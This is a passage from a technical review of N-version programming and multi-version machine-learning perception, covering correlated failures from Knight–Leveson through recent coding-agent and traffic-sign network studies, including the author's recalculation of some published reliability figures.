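*Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a study from HTW Berlin, uses three neural networks that each mark which pixels of a camera image belong to an automated train's own track. Disagreement between the networks is used to decide when the train should slow down or stop. The researchers tested two voters on 2,328 images from a Norwegian railway line.

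The first voter selects the whole output of the network with the highest confidence score. It chose the best of the three outputs in 56.9% of images and the worst in just over 10%. In one tunnel image, a network found no track but had a confidence of 1.0. The voter selected that network's output, although the other two networks had found parts of the track.

The second voter takes a 2-out-of-3 vote on every pixel, so it can combine the correct parts of different outputs, which the first voter can't do. Its result was better than the best single network's in 32% of images and better than the middle-ranked network's in almost 85%. It was worse than all three networks in only 13 images, and never by more than 0.01 in IoU.

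Both designs then multiply the confidence of the result by the average IoU between the three networks' outputs. If the product is below 0.56, the train slows down or stops. In the tunnel, the empty output had an IoU of zero with each of the others, so the average was at most 1/3 and the adjusted confidence fell below the threshold, even though the selected network's own confidence was 1.0. Three networks that all marked the same wrong track would pass this check.

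The results are probably optimistic. The researchers chose the pixel threshold and the 0.56 limit using the test images, which came from a line that also supplied training images. They set the limit where the curves for average accuracy and availability crossed, which doesn't account for how much worse it is to follow the wrong track than to stop unnecessarily. They acknowledge that most of the test scenes were simple, and that IoU doesn't measure how far the predicted track is from the real one.

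### Majority voting and recovery blocks

A recovery block runs another version only if the first output fails an acceptance test. Such a test is hard to write for image classification. *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems* (Afrin and Machida, 2024) uses agreement between two fast networks instead. If the two agree, their answer becomes the output. Otherwise, a vision transformer (ViT), which is slower but usually more accurate, also runs. In the *independent* recovery block, the transformer's answer is final. In the *dependent* one, the system takes a majority vote of all three answers and gives no answer if they all differ.

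The dependent recovery block always gives the same result as a majority vote, because a third network can't overturn two that agree. It only saves time. Afrin and Machida define reliability as the share of all images that the system classifies correctly, but their figures don't fit this definition. For the four-network system on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the reliability of 95.5% and the refusal rate of 11.0% add up to more than 100%. The reliability figures must be shares of the answered images. Converted to counts, the results for 10,000 CIFAR-100 images are:

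| System | Right | Wrong | Refused | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT alone | 9,175 | 825 | 0 | 8.3 ms |
| Three networks, majority vote | 8,975 | 638 | 387 | 19.2 ms |
| Three networks, dependent recovery block | 8,975 | 638 | 387 | 11.3 ms |
| Three networks, independent recovery block | 9,165 | 835 | 0 | 11.3 ms |
| Four networks, majority vote | 8,500 | 401 | 1,099 | 23.5 ms |

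Voting among three networks gave 187 fewer wrong answers than the transformer alone, but also 200 fewer right ones, because it refused to answer on 387 images. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens after a refusal. On CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten classes, voting brought no benefit. It gave about 133 wrong answers and 30 refusals, while the transformer alone gave 131 wrong answers and no refusals.

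The time saving also depends on the hardware. All the networks ran on one graphics card, and the majority vote took longer than the three networks' individual times combined. On three separate processors, the vote would take about as long as the slowest network. A recovery block is fast on average, but when the first two networks disagree, it has to run the third before giving an answer. A car's designers would have to plan for that slower case, which occurs with the images that are hardest to classify.

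### Faults in the voter

Every output passes through the voter, so a fault there can make the system fail even when all the versions are correct. If three versions each fail on one demand in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three demands in a million. A voter that fails once in 10,000 demands would then cause almost all of the system's failures. Running several copies of the voter wouldn't remove a mistake in its program.

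The voter has to be simple enough to verify. A 2-out-of-3 vote on a brake command takes only a few lines of code. A voter for detected objects also has to match the versions' bounding boxes, and one such voter, built for a railway, needs a confidence formula and two thresholds that its developers tuned on data.

Two-channel systems like the reactor protection described earlier can work without a voter. In Bishop's example, the CANDU nuclear reactor, two different computer systems operate separate shutdown mechanisms. The drawback is that a false alarm in either system stops the reactor.

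## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

A voter can correct an error only if most of the versions avoid it. Suppose each of three versions fails on a random input with probability p, and their failures are independent. A 2-out-of-3 vote fails if exactly two versions fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. The total is

3p² − 2p³.

With p = 10⁻³ this is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so voting makes failures more than 300 times rarer. With five versions, the vote would fail on only about one input in 100 million. Both figures assume that the versions fail independently. If they did, a few programs of ordinary quality could form a very reliable system, but keeping the teams apart is not enough to make their failures independent.

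### Hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers who could write the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on x. If two programmers are chosen independently at random and work separately, each one's program fails on x with probability θ(x). The two programs' failures on that input are independent, so the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)².

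In operation the input is random too, so both quantities have to be averaged over all inputs:

p = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

The last step follows from the definition of variance. Var(θ) is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise the two programs fail together with probability greater than p². This happens even if the programmers don't influence each other. If one program has failed, the input was probably hard, which makes the other program more likely to have failed too.

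Eckhardt and Lee compare separately written programs failing on the same inputs to two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails with probability ½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give.

The effect is much larger for programs, because most inputs are easy and a few are hard. A 2-out-of-3 vote fails with probability E[3θ² − 2θ³]. In the earlier two-channel example, 1% of inputs were hard (θ = 0.1) and the rest never caused a failure, so p was 10⁻³. With three such versions, the vote fails with probability 0.01 × (3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³) = 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. Voting makes failures only 3.6 times rarer, whereas it would make them about 300 times rarer if the versions failed independently.

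The table shows how much the distribution of failures across inputs matters. In every row, a single version fails on one input in 1,000.

| Share of inputs that are hard | θ on those inputs | Failure probability, 3 versions | Failure probability, 5 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10% | 0.01 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 0.1 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
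| 0.2% | 0.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.125% | 0.8 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |

In the last row, most programmers get the hard inputs wrong, so the faulty versions usually outvote the correct ones and adding versions makes the system worse. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting is, on average, no worse than a single version if no input makes more than half of the programmers' versions fail. When some inputs do, extra versions reduce failures on the easier inputs but increase them on the hardest. In one of their examples, the failure probability was lowest with seven versions and rose as more were added.

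They also worked through a case they considered realistic, in which about 99% of inputs caused no failures and no input caused more than 10% of programmers' versions to fail. A single version failed with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴. If versions had failed independently, five would have brought the probability of failure below 10⁻⁹, but because some inputs were harder than others, it took seventeen.

Eckhardt and Lee had to make up these distributions because hardly anyone had measured θ. Their formulas also describe an average over all the versions that might have been written. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, but a developer can't count on getting such a pair.

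### Using different methods

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989, in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*. Suppose one team has to use method A and another method B, for example different algorithms. An input that is hard by one method may be easy by the other, so each method has its own function, θ_A or θ_B. The probability that both versions fail is

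P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

This is the covariance that Littlewood and Rushby avoided having to estimate in their reactor calculation. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two versions built by different methods could fail together less often than if they failed independently.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard for each method, and a tenth of the programmers using that method fail on each of them. Two versions written with different methods never fail together if the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap, and they fail together with probability 10⁻⁴ if the sets are identical, as in the two-channel example. If the methods share just 1% of their hard inputs, the versions fail together as often as independent versions would. Doing better than independence requires an even smaller overlap, which is unlikely when the difficulty lies in the problem itself, such as an awkward piece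 of geometry.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program, part of an imaginary anti-missile system, takes up to 100 points from a radar, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

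The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each had fifteen worked examples for debugging. Each program then had to pass 200 random acceptance tests, and each was given a different set so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. The students also had to use a supplied function for comparing decimal numbers, because rounding differences had caused false disagreements in an earlier experiment.

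Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a separately tested "gold" program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 output values differed from the gold program's. They estimated that the million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of operation, if the radar detected one unusual event every ten minutes.

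Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times. But they often failed together:

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

This makes 1,255 inputs on which at least two programs failed. To find out how many to expect by chance, Knight and Leveson took each program's own failure rate and calculated P, the probability that two or more independent programs with those rates would fail on one input. With n inputs and K shared failures, the test statistic is

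z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

If the programs failed independently, the expected number of inputs on which more than one fails, nP, would be 127, according to Shape of Code. The standard deviation is about 11, so the observed number is roughly 100 standard deviations too high. Knight and Leveson calculated z = 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence with 99% confidence.

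Programs written on opposite sides of the country failed on the same inputs, so a common teacher or textbook at one university does not explain the overlap. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. The student with the most real-time programming experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the same mistakes as others.

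### The faults behind the overlap

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them appeared in two or more programs. The faults unique to one program were mostly slips. For example, one programmer typed y[i] instead of y[j]. The program passed its 200 acceptance tests, but the error caused 1,297 failures in a million runs.

The shared faults were more often errors of understanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This gives the same answer in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of small angles are so close that a comparison with limited precision can treat them as equal. The cosines of 1° and 2°, for example, differ by only 0.05%. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times. The same misunderstanding can cause mostly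 separate failures, depending on the code around it.

Another condition depended on whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle calculated at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson were puzzled to find this happening with mistakes in apparently unrelated parts of the code. They concluded that shared failures depend on the function each program computes for a particular input, not on whether the faulty lines look alike. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later examined the faults in detail.

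All of this fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which a few inputs are especially hard to handle correctly. Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, and the students gave very similar answers. Debugging may make the overlap between the versions' failures worse, because compilers and tests catch slips more easily than misunderstandings, which the tester may share. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies a trade-off in which testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

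### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. Avizienis had called the low probability of similar errors the method's "fundamental conjecture". He argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered the objections one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

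The critics claimed that their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had produced different results. In a study with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares outputs, not faults, and that the UCLA group had published no analysis of how often its programs failed together. The group also had not tested for independence. The eleven faults found in the six programs after acceptance again included an identical pair, a higher proportion than before acceptance.

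The critics also called the programming casual and said that 200 tests were far too few for safety-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure would not have been good enough for a real system. But the students had also tested their programs themselves before the acceptance tests. The average failure rate was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an earlier UCLA experiment, although that experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs. Better programs might still fail on the same inputs less often, but the critics had no experiment showing this.

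Avizienis considered the problem in Knight and Leveson's six-page specification too small to allow much diversity, and pointed to the 64-page specification in the UCLA study. Knight and Leveson replied that theirs was short because it left out all advice on how to solve the problem. The UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results so that the voter could compare them, and the UCLA group had admitted that this limited diversity. Bishop warned that cross-check points could cause this loss of diversity.

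One of the critics, Mark Joseph, objected that Knight and Leveson counted a system failure whenever a majority of versions were wrong, even if the wrong outputs differed and the voter would find no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if it gives no output when it should. This is right for a flight control program that can't stop, but a railway signal can turn red, so the difference between a wrong output and no output matters there. Knight and Leveson repeated the vote separately for each output value, and the published results for these programs did not change.

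The strongest reply to the critics came from a larger experiment led by NASA, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. According to Knight and Leveson, the researchers also found that the failures weren't independent.

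Both sides used students and small programs, so neither could say much about professional teams. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied. They claimed only that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming that the versions fail independently, not that the technique was useless.

### Many versions or one good one

Voting can be worthwhile even when programs don't fail independently. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated the average failure rate across every possible group of three Knight–Leveson programs. On average, a single program failed on about 698 inputs in a million and a group of three on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the same programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on only about 1 in a million, so overlapping failures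 made the improvement much smaller than it would otherwise have been.

As Littlewood and colleagues summarise it, Les Hatton argued for N-version programming in 1997 by comparing two ways of spending the same money. A developer can pay for three programs of ordinary quality and a voter, or put all the effort into one state-of-the-art program. Hatton judged that voting among three ordinary programs would bring a larger improvement than the extra effort on a single program. He also expected the advantage of voting to grow as the programs became more reliable.

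Littlewood and colleagues tested the second claim by removing the worst programs from the Knight–Leveson set, to imitate a better development process. Voting improved reliability only 7-fold without the worst four programs, but 59-fold without the worst ten and 92-fold without the worst fifteen. The trend is uneven but on the whole supports Hatton.

The NASA experiment points the other way. Its programs ran under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures, which made the programs more or less reliable. Here the conditions are in order of how often a single version failed:

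| Failure probability, one version | Failure probability, 2-out-of-3 vote | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 times |
| 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 times |
| 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 times |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 times |
| 6.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 64 times |
| 2.9 × 10⁻² | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 12 times |

The most reliable versions gained the least from voting. If extra effort made a single program three times more reliable, it would be more reliable than voting under the first condition and much less reliable under the fifth. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Their own modelling showed that the dependence between versions could rise or fall as the versions improved, and they concluded that a developer can't tell in advance which will happen. Hatton may well be right about a particular project,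 but his argument doesn't establish a general rule.

Regardless of the trend, voting also limits the damage from choosing a bad program, because two ordinary programs can outvote a poor one. Six of the Knight–Leveson programs never failed in a million runs, so any one of them would have been at least as good as a group of three, but a developer with only the 200 acceptance tests couldn't have picked them out. Even the worst program, which failed on almost 1% of inputs, had a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests.

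### The same experiment with coding agents

Cost was the main practical objection to N-version programming until AI systems largely removed it. Two 2026 studies tested whether programs written by different AI models fail independently. In both, the models wrote ordinary programs from a description, and the programs then ran without the models. The results apply to code that models write, not to networks that steer a car or recognise a pedestrian during operation.

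Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that can write, run and correct programs. They combined five agent products, 23 underlying models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, each of which wrote one program. Of these programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs. The students' results come from Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the last row is calculated from the expected number of shared-failure inputs.

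| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per million, one program | 698 | 387.44 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail, if independent | 127 | 115.36 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Mean failures per million, 2-out-of-3 vote | 37 | 130.99 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

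The agents' programs were better individually and had fewer shared-failure inputs, but they gained much less from voting, only about a factor of three. The number of shared-failure inputs doesn't show why, because it counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or eighteen, and eighteen failures are far more likely to make the vote wrong.

One mistake accounts for nearly all of the overlap. In each language, there were 419 inputs on which at least two programs failed. If 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and one other pair shared ten more, the total would be exactly the 429 inputs in the table. This would also reproduce the mean of 130.99 failures per group of three and the number of groups that ever failed, 5,452 out of 17,296. Eckhardt and Lee's formula, with θ = 18/48 on 419 inputs in a million, predicts a similar mean of about 133 failures.

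Two of the fifteen conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs mistakenly calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles are very different when the points are nearly in a line. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the radius in the condition is 6, a program with this mistake reports that the points don't fit.

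Changing the language or the agent didn't prevent this. Of the pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of 158 pairs from different agents. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but whether three points fit inside a circle is a clear question. Their explanation better fits a smaller fault in two other conditions, where the specification didn't say which of two angles to compare. With limited precision, that choice changed the answer in borderline cases, much as the cosines did for the students.

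Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Much of the reduction in mean failures, however, comes from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined. Without that program, the mean for one version would be about 173, and voting would reduce it to between 123 and 136, depending on whether the removed program had also made the circle mistake. All eleven accepted programs from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, processed the million inputs without a failure, so a developer who had used only Codex would have had no failures for voting to correct in this test.

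Writing several versions of a program may be more useful during development than in operation. If 18 programs report that three points don't fit in a circle and 30 report that they do, running them side by side exposes the disagreement, and an engineer can work out which group is right. Ron and colleagues suggest using shared faults to find unclear parts of a specification. Comparing the programs' outputs can't reveal a mistake that every program makes.

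### How much of the possible gain remains

A single specification can't show whether this pattern is typical. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 programming contest problems. They used five languages and three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for unconventional solutions, and excluded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

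For each pair of programs, the study compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, they would share F₁F₂/T failures on average by chance. For two programs that each fail three of ten tests, that is 0.9 shared failures, and sharing all three would be three standard deviations above chance. Across all pairs, the average was 2.04 standard deviations above chance on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows.

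The calculation assumes that all tests in a group are equally hard, but in Eckhardt and Lee's model, differences in difficulty are enough to produce shared failures. The excess therefore doesn't prove that the models learned their mistakes from the same training data, though shared failures can lead a voter to select a wrong output whatever their cause.

Nogueira and colleagues also measured *redundancy effectiveness*, the improvement from voting as a share of the improvement that independent failures would have given:

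| Programs combined | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most. Changing the prompt, even to request creative solutions, made almost no difference. The reported reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. These values are doubtful because Nogueira and colleagues define reliability as the share of programs that pass every test, and their other counts put that share at about 68% for single programs. The comparison between one model and several is more informative, since its result held for all twelve models.

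The choice of models mattered more than the number of versions. The best-matched pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, got 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five. Five versions from a pair of weaker models did worse than a single program would have, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts when most versions fail on the same hard inputs. The most reliable pair scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. Hatton assumes that a much better single version is expensive, but here a developer could get one by choosing a different model.

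The contest problems date from 2021 and may have been in some models' training data, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. They also inspected about 650 faulty programs from fifteen of the problems by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of using only totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its values were arranged. Comparing only the failed tests would have made these programs seem much more diverse than they were.

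## Whether learned models fail on different inputs

When the versions are neural networks that learned the task from examples, developers can vary much more than the programming language or the prompt. The benefit still depends on *error overlap* (α), the share of one model's errors that another model also makes. If one model is wrong with probability p, both are wrong with probability αp.

If the two models failed independently, α would equal the second model's error rate. Two networks that are each wrong on 5% of images would then fail together on 0.25% of them. With α = 0.5, they fail together on 2.5%, ten times as often.

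### What developers can vary

- Initial weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs give different networks even with the same design and data.
- Architecture, meaning the number, type and arrangement of a network's layers, or a different learning algorithm altogether.
- Training data, and the objective that the training procedure optimises.
- Input. Each version can have its own camera, another type of sensor or an altered copy of the same image.
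- Task framing. One network might draw boxes around pedestrians while another labels every pixel.

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared several ways to make models differ, using ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They paired a typical network, ResNet-50, with others of similar accuracy and counted the images that exactly one of the pair classified correctly. When accuracy is held fixed, a higher count means fewer shared errors. Changing only the initial weights reduced shared errors least. Changing the training settings, architecture, training objective or dataset reduced them progressively more, in that order.

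The most different pair was ResNet-50 and ALIGN, a model trained on a separate large dataset. ResNet-50 classified 76.5% of images correctly and ALIGN 75.5%, but combining their probabilities raised accuracy to 83.4%. Models trained on different data also had different strengths. CLIP-S did better than ResNet-50 on man-made objects but worse on nature.

Machida points out in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* that developers normally use all their data to train the best single model, so splitting the data among versions can make every version worse. He kept the data fixed and varied the rest. His first version was a small convolutional neural network (CNN), the usual design for images, which misclassified 109 of 10,000 handwritten digits and 130 of 2,520 Belgian traffic signs. The last two columns, calculated from his counts, show how many of those errors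 a second version repeated. If the versions failed independently, the last column would match the second column.

| Second version | Its own error rate, signs | CNN's digit errors repeated | CNN's sign errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 15% | 75% | 88% |
| Support vector machine | 12% | 67% | 72% |
| Network without convolutions | 10% | 51% | 82% |
| CNN with an extra convolutional layer | 6% | 42% | 74% |
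| Same CNN, image shifted | 24% | 64% | 84% |
| Same CNN, image rotated | 22% | 70% | 78% |
| Same CNN, noise added to image | 6% | 85% | 98% |

Every overlap is far above the level expected if the models failed independently. Adding noise to the image changes almost nothing. Machida recommends altered inputs as an easy first step because they raise the chance that at least one answer is right, but on the signs, noise raised that chance only from 94.8% to 95.0%.

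A three-way vote among the CNN, the random forest and the support vector machine would have failed on 193 digits. Used alone, the CNN failed on 109, so the two weaker versions outvoted it when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong. If the three versions' errors had been independent, the vote would have been expected to fail on about 15 digits.

Machida concludes that diverse versions are mainly useful for detecting errors. However, if a system accepted a sign's classification only when the CNN and the network without convolutions agreed, it would catch at least 24 of the CNN's 130 errors but withhold 141 of its correct answers.

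There is less evidence about varying sensors and task framing. The Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System* describes a car with two cameras that can run two models on one image, one model on two images, or two models on two images. The best choice depends on how the errors correlate, which developers have to measure. In the five-camera test described earlier, at least one version was more likely to find each object, but the combined output scored lower. A LiDAR should share fewer errors with a camera than a second camera does, because darkness doesn't affect it, but heavy fog can make both LiDAR and cameras fail. The attack experiments described earlier only partly support varying the task framing, because an attack designed for both tasks degraded both.

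### Why the overlap stays high

If the training images include few pedestrians carrying large objects, every network trained on them has the same gap, whatever its architecture. Similarly, if annotators leave half-hidden pedestrians unmarked, each network learns to ignore them. These misses are scored as correct on a test set labelled by the same rules, so the measured α would not reflect them.

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds pretraining as a cause of correlated failures. Developers often fine-tune a foundation model on their own data, so two versions fine-tuned on separate data can still inherit the same weaknesses from it.

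The largest recent measurements come from language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses among the wrong options. In a second set of 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random guesses. Unlike α, this rate is calculated only over questions that both models got wrong, but it matters for voting because a voter can detect two errors only if they differ.

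In the first set, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. The tendency of good models to fail only on the hardest questions explains little of it, because similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. Switching to a quite different architecture may not reduce shared errors much.

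*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, even though different companies built the models. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architectures as causes, but the correlations don't show how much each contributes. Some of the questions may also have leaked into the training data.

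Running one model several times is no substitute for using separate versions. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had six vision-language models follow paths through images and report a sequence of colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, though a great many wrong sequences were possible.

Road-sign classifiers are much smaller and narrower than these models, so the percentages don't apply to them. The same causes still affect perception, particularly as developers build more detectors on the same few pretrained networks.

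### Three traffic-sign networks

In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025), Wen, Mendonça and colleagues measured α for a possible three-version system and used it to predict the system's reliability. They trained three networks on the same German traffic signs and tested them on 12,630 images. AlexNet was wrong on 4.0%, LeNet on 7.0% and ResNet50 on 7.9%, so the average error rate p was 6.3%.

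For each pair, they divided the number of shared errors by the larger of the two networks' error counts. The average over the three pairs was α = 0.37. Dividing by the larger count makes the overlap look smaller when the networks differ in accuracy. In Machida's sign test, for example, the random forest repeated 88% of the CNN's errors, but these made up only 31% of the random forest's errors.

A 2-out-of-3 vote fails when at least two networks are wrong. A given pair is wrong together with probability αp. If the third network then also fails with probability α, all three are wrong with probability α²p, and exactly two are wrong with probability 3(αp − α²p). The total, which is equation 1 in the paper, is

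F = 3αp(1 − α) + α²p.

With the measured values this is 0.0440 + 0.0086 = 0.0526, so the reliability is 0.947. Wen and colleagues report 0.989 instead. When they apply the formula to three working networks, they write it as

F = [3αp(1 − α) + α²]p,

which multiplies the first term by p a second time and shrinks it from 0.0440 to 0.0028.

The published value is impossible under the paper's assumptions. Two of the networks are both wrong on a fraction αp of the images, about 2.3%, and the vote fails on all of those whatever the third network does, so the vote's reliability can't exceed about 0.977. Machida, who co-wrote the paper, uses the formula without the extra p in his study of digits and signs.

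The corrected 0.947 is also an estimate. An image that two networks misclassify is probably hard, so the third may fail on it more often than α implies. In that case, all three would fail together on more images and, with the pairwise overlaps fixed, at least two would fail on fewer images in total. The true figure probably lies between 0.947 and 0.977. AlexNet alone scored 0.960, so these averages don't show whether voting helped, but counting the vote's errors on the test images would.

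### Damaged networks and rejuvenation

Wen and colleagues also modelled faults that appear during operation, such as a flipped bit in memory or an attacker's change to the weights. In their model, each network is in one of three states. A *healthy* network makes only its ordinary errors, a *compromised* network still answers but is wrong more often, and a *non-functional* network has stopped answering. To imitate a compromised network, they replaced one weight in the first layer with a random value, which raised the average error rate from 6.3% to 24.0%.

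*Rejuvenation* means reloading a clean copy of a network from protected memory. The system reloads a network that has stopped answering. It can also reload a randomly chosen network at fixed intervals, since a compromised network may show no sign of trouble. In the main calculation, a healthy network took an average of 1,523 s (about 25 minutes) to become compromised, and a compromised one took the same time on average to stop answering. Each reload took half a second, and periodic reloads occurred every 300 s. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the fault times are very uncertain. They also assume that the voter and the reloading mechanism never fail.

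The extra factor p affects two of the states with three working networks:

| Healthy networks | Compromised networks | Published reliability | With equation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.947 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.927 | 0.799 |

According to the published values, damaging the last healthy network would raise the system's reliability from 0.816 to 0.927. When reliability is calculated with equation 1, it falls with each additional damaged network, as it should.

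The error also affects the results for the whole system, which are averages of these values weighted by the time the system spends in each state. Without periodic reloading, the system spends about a quarter of its time in each state. Weighting the published values this way reproduces the published average of 0.903, and weighting the corrected values gives 0.861. The corrected average with reloading is an estimate.

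| System | Without periodic reloading | With periodic reloading |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two networks | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three networks, published | 0.903 | 0.953 |
| Three networks, corrected | 0.86 | about 0.92 |

After the correction, three networks are hardly better than a single network of average quality. Under the same model, AlexNet alone with periodic reloading would reach about 0.94.

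Reloading still helps in every row, but only against damage to the running copy. It restores the weights the developers trained, including any flaws, so a network that misreads a snow-covered sign will misread it again after a reload. Wen and colleagues suggest loading a different network each time, which might help if the replacement has different weaknesses.

### Why two networks appear to beat three

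Wen and colleagues report that two networks with reloading outperform three, 0.967 to 0.953. They explain that the two-network voter may skip an answer when the networks disagree, and their calculation counts every skipped answer as a success.

Two healthy networks are both wrong on 2.3% of images, and exactly one is wrong on another 7.9%. The pair therefore agrees on the correct answer for about 90% of images, while one average network is correct on 94%. Counting a missing answer as a failure lowers the pair's reliability from 0.977 to 0.90. The calculation for three networks is stricter because it counts a failure whenever two are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ and the voter finds no majority.

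Wen and colleagues warn that their result doesn't hold when skipping is unsafe, for example if the networks keep disagreeing until the car reaches a stop sign.

### The driving tests

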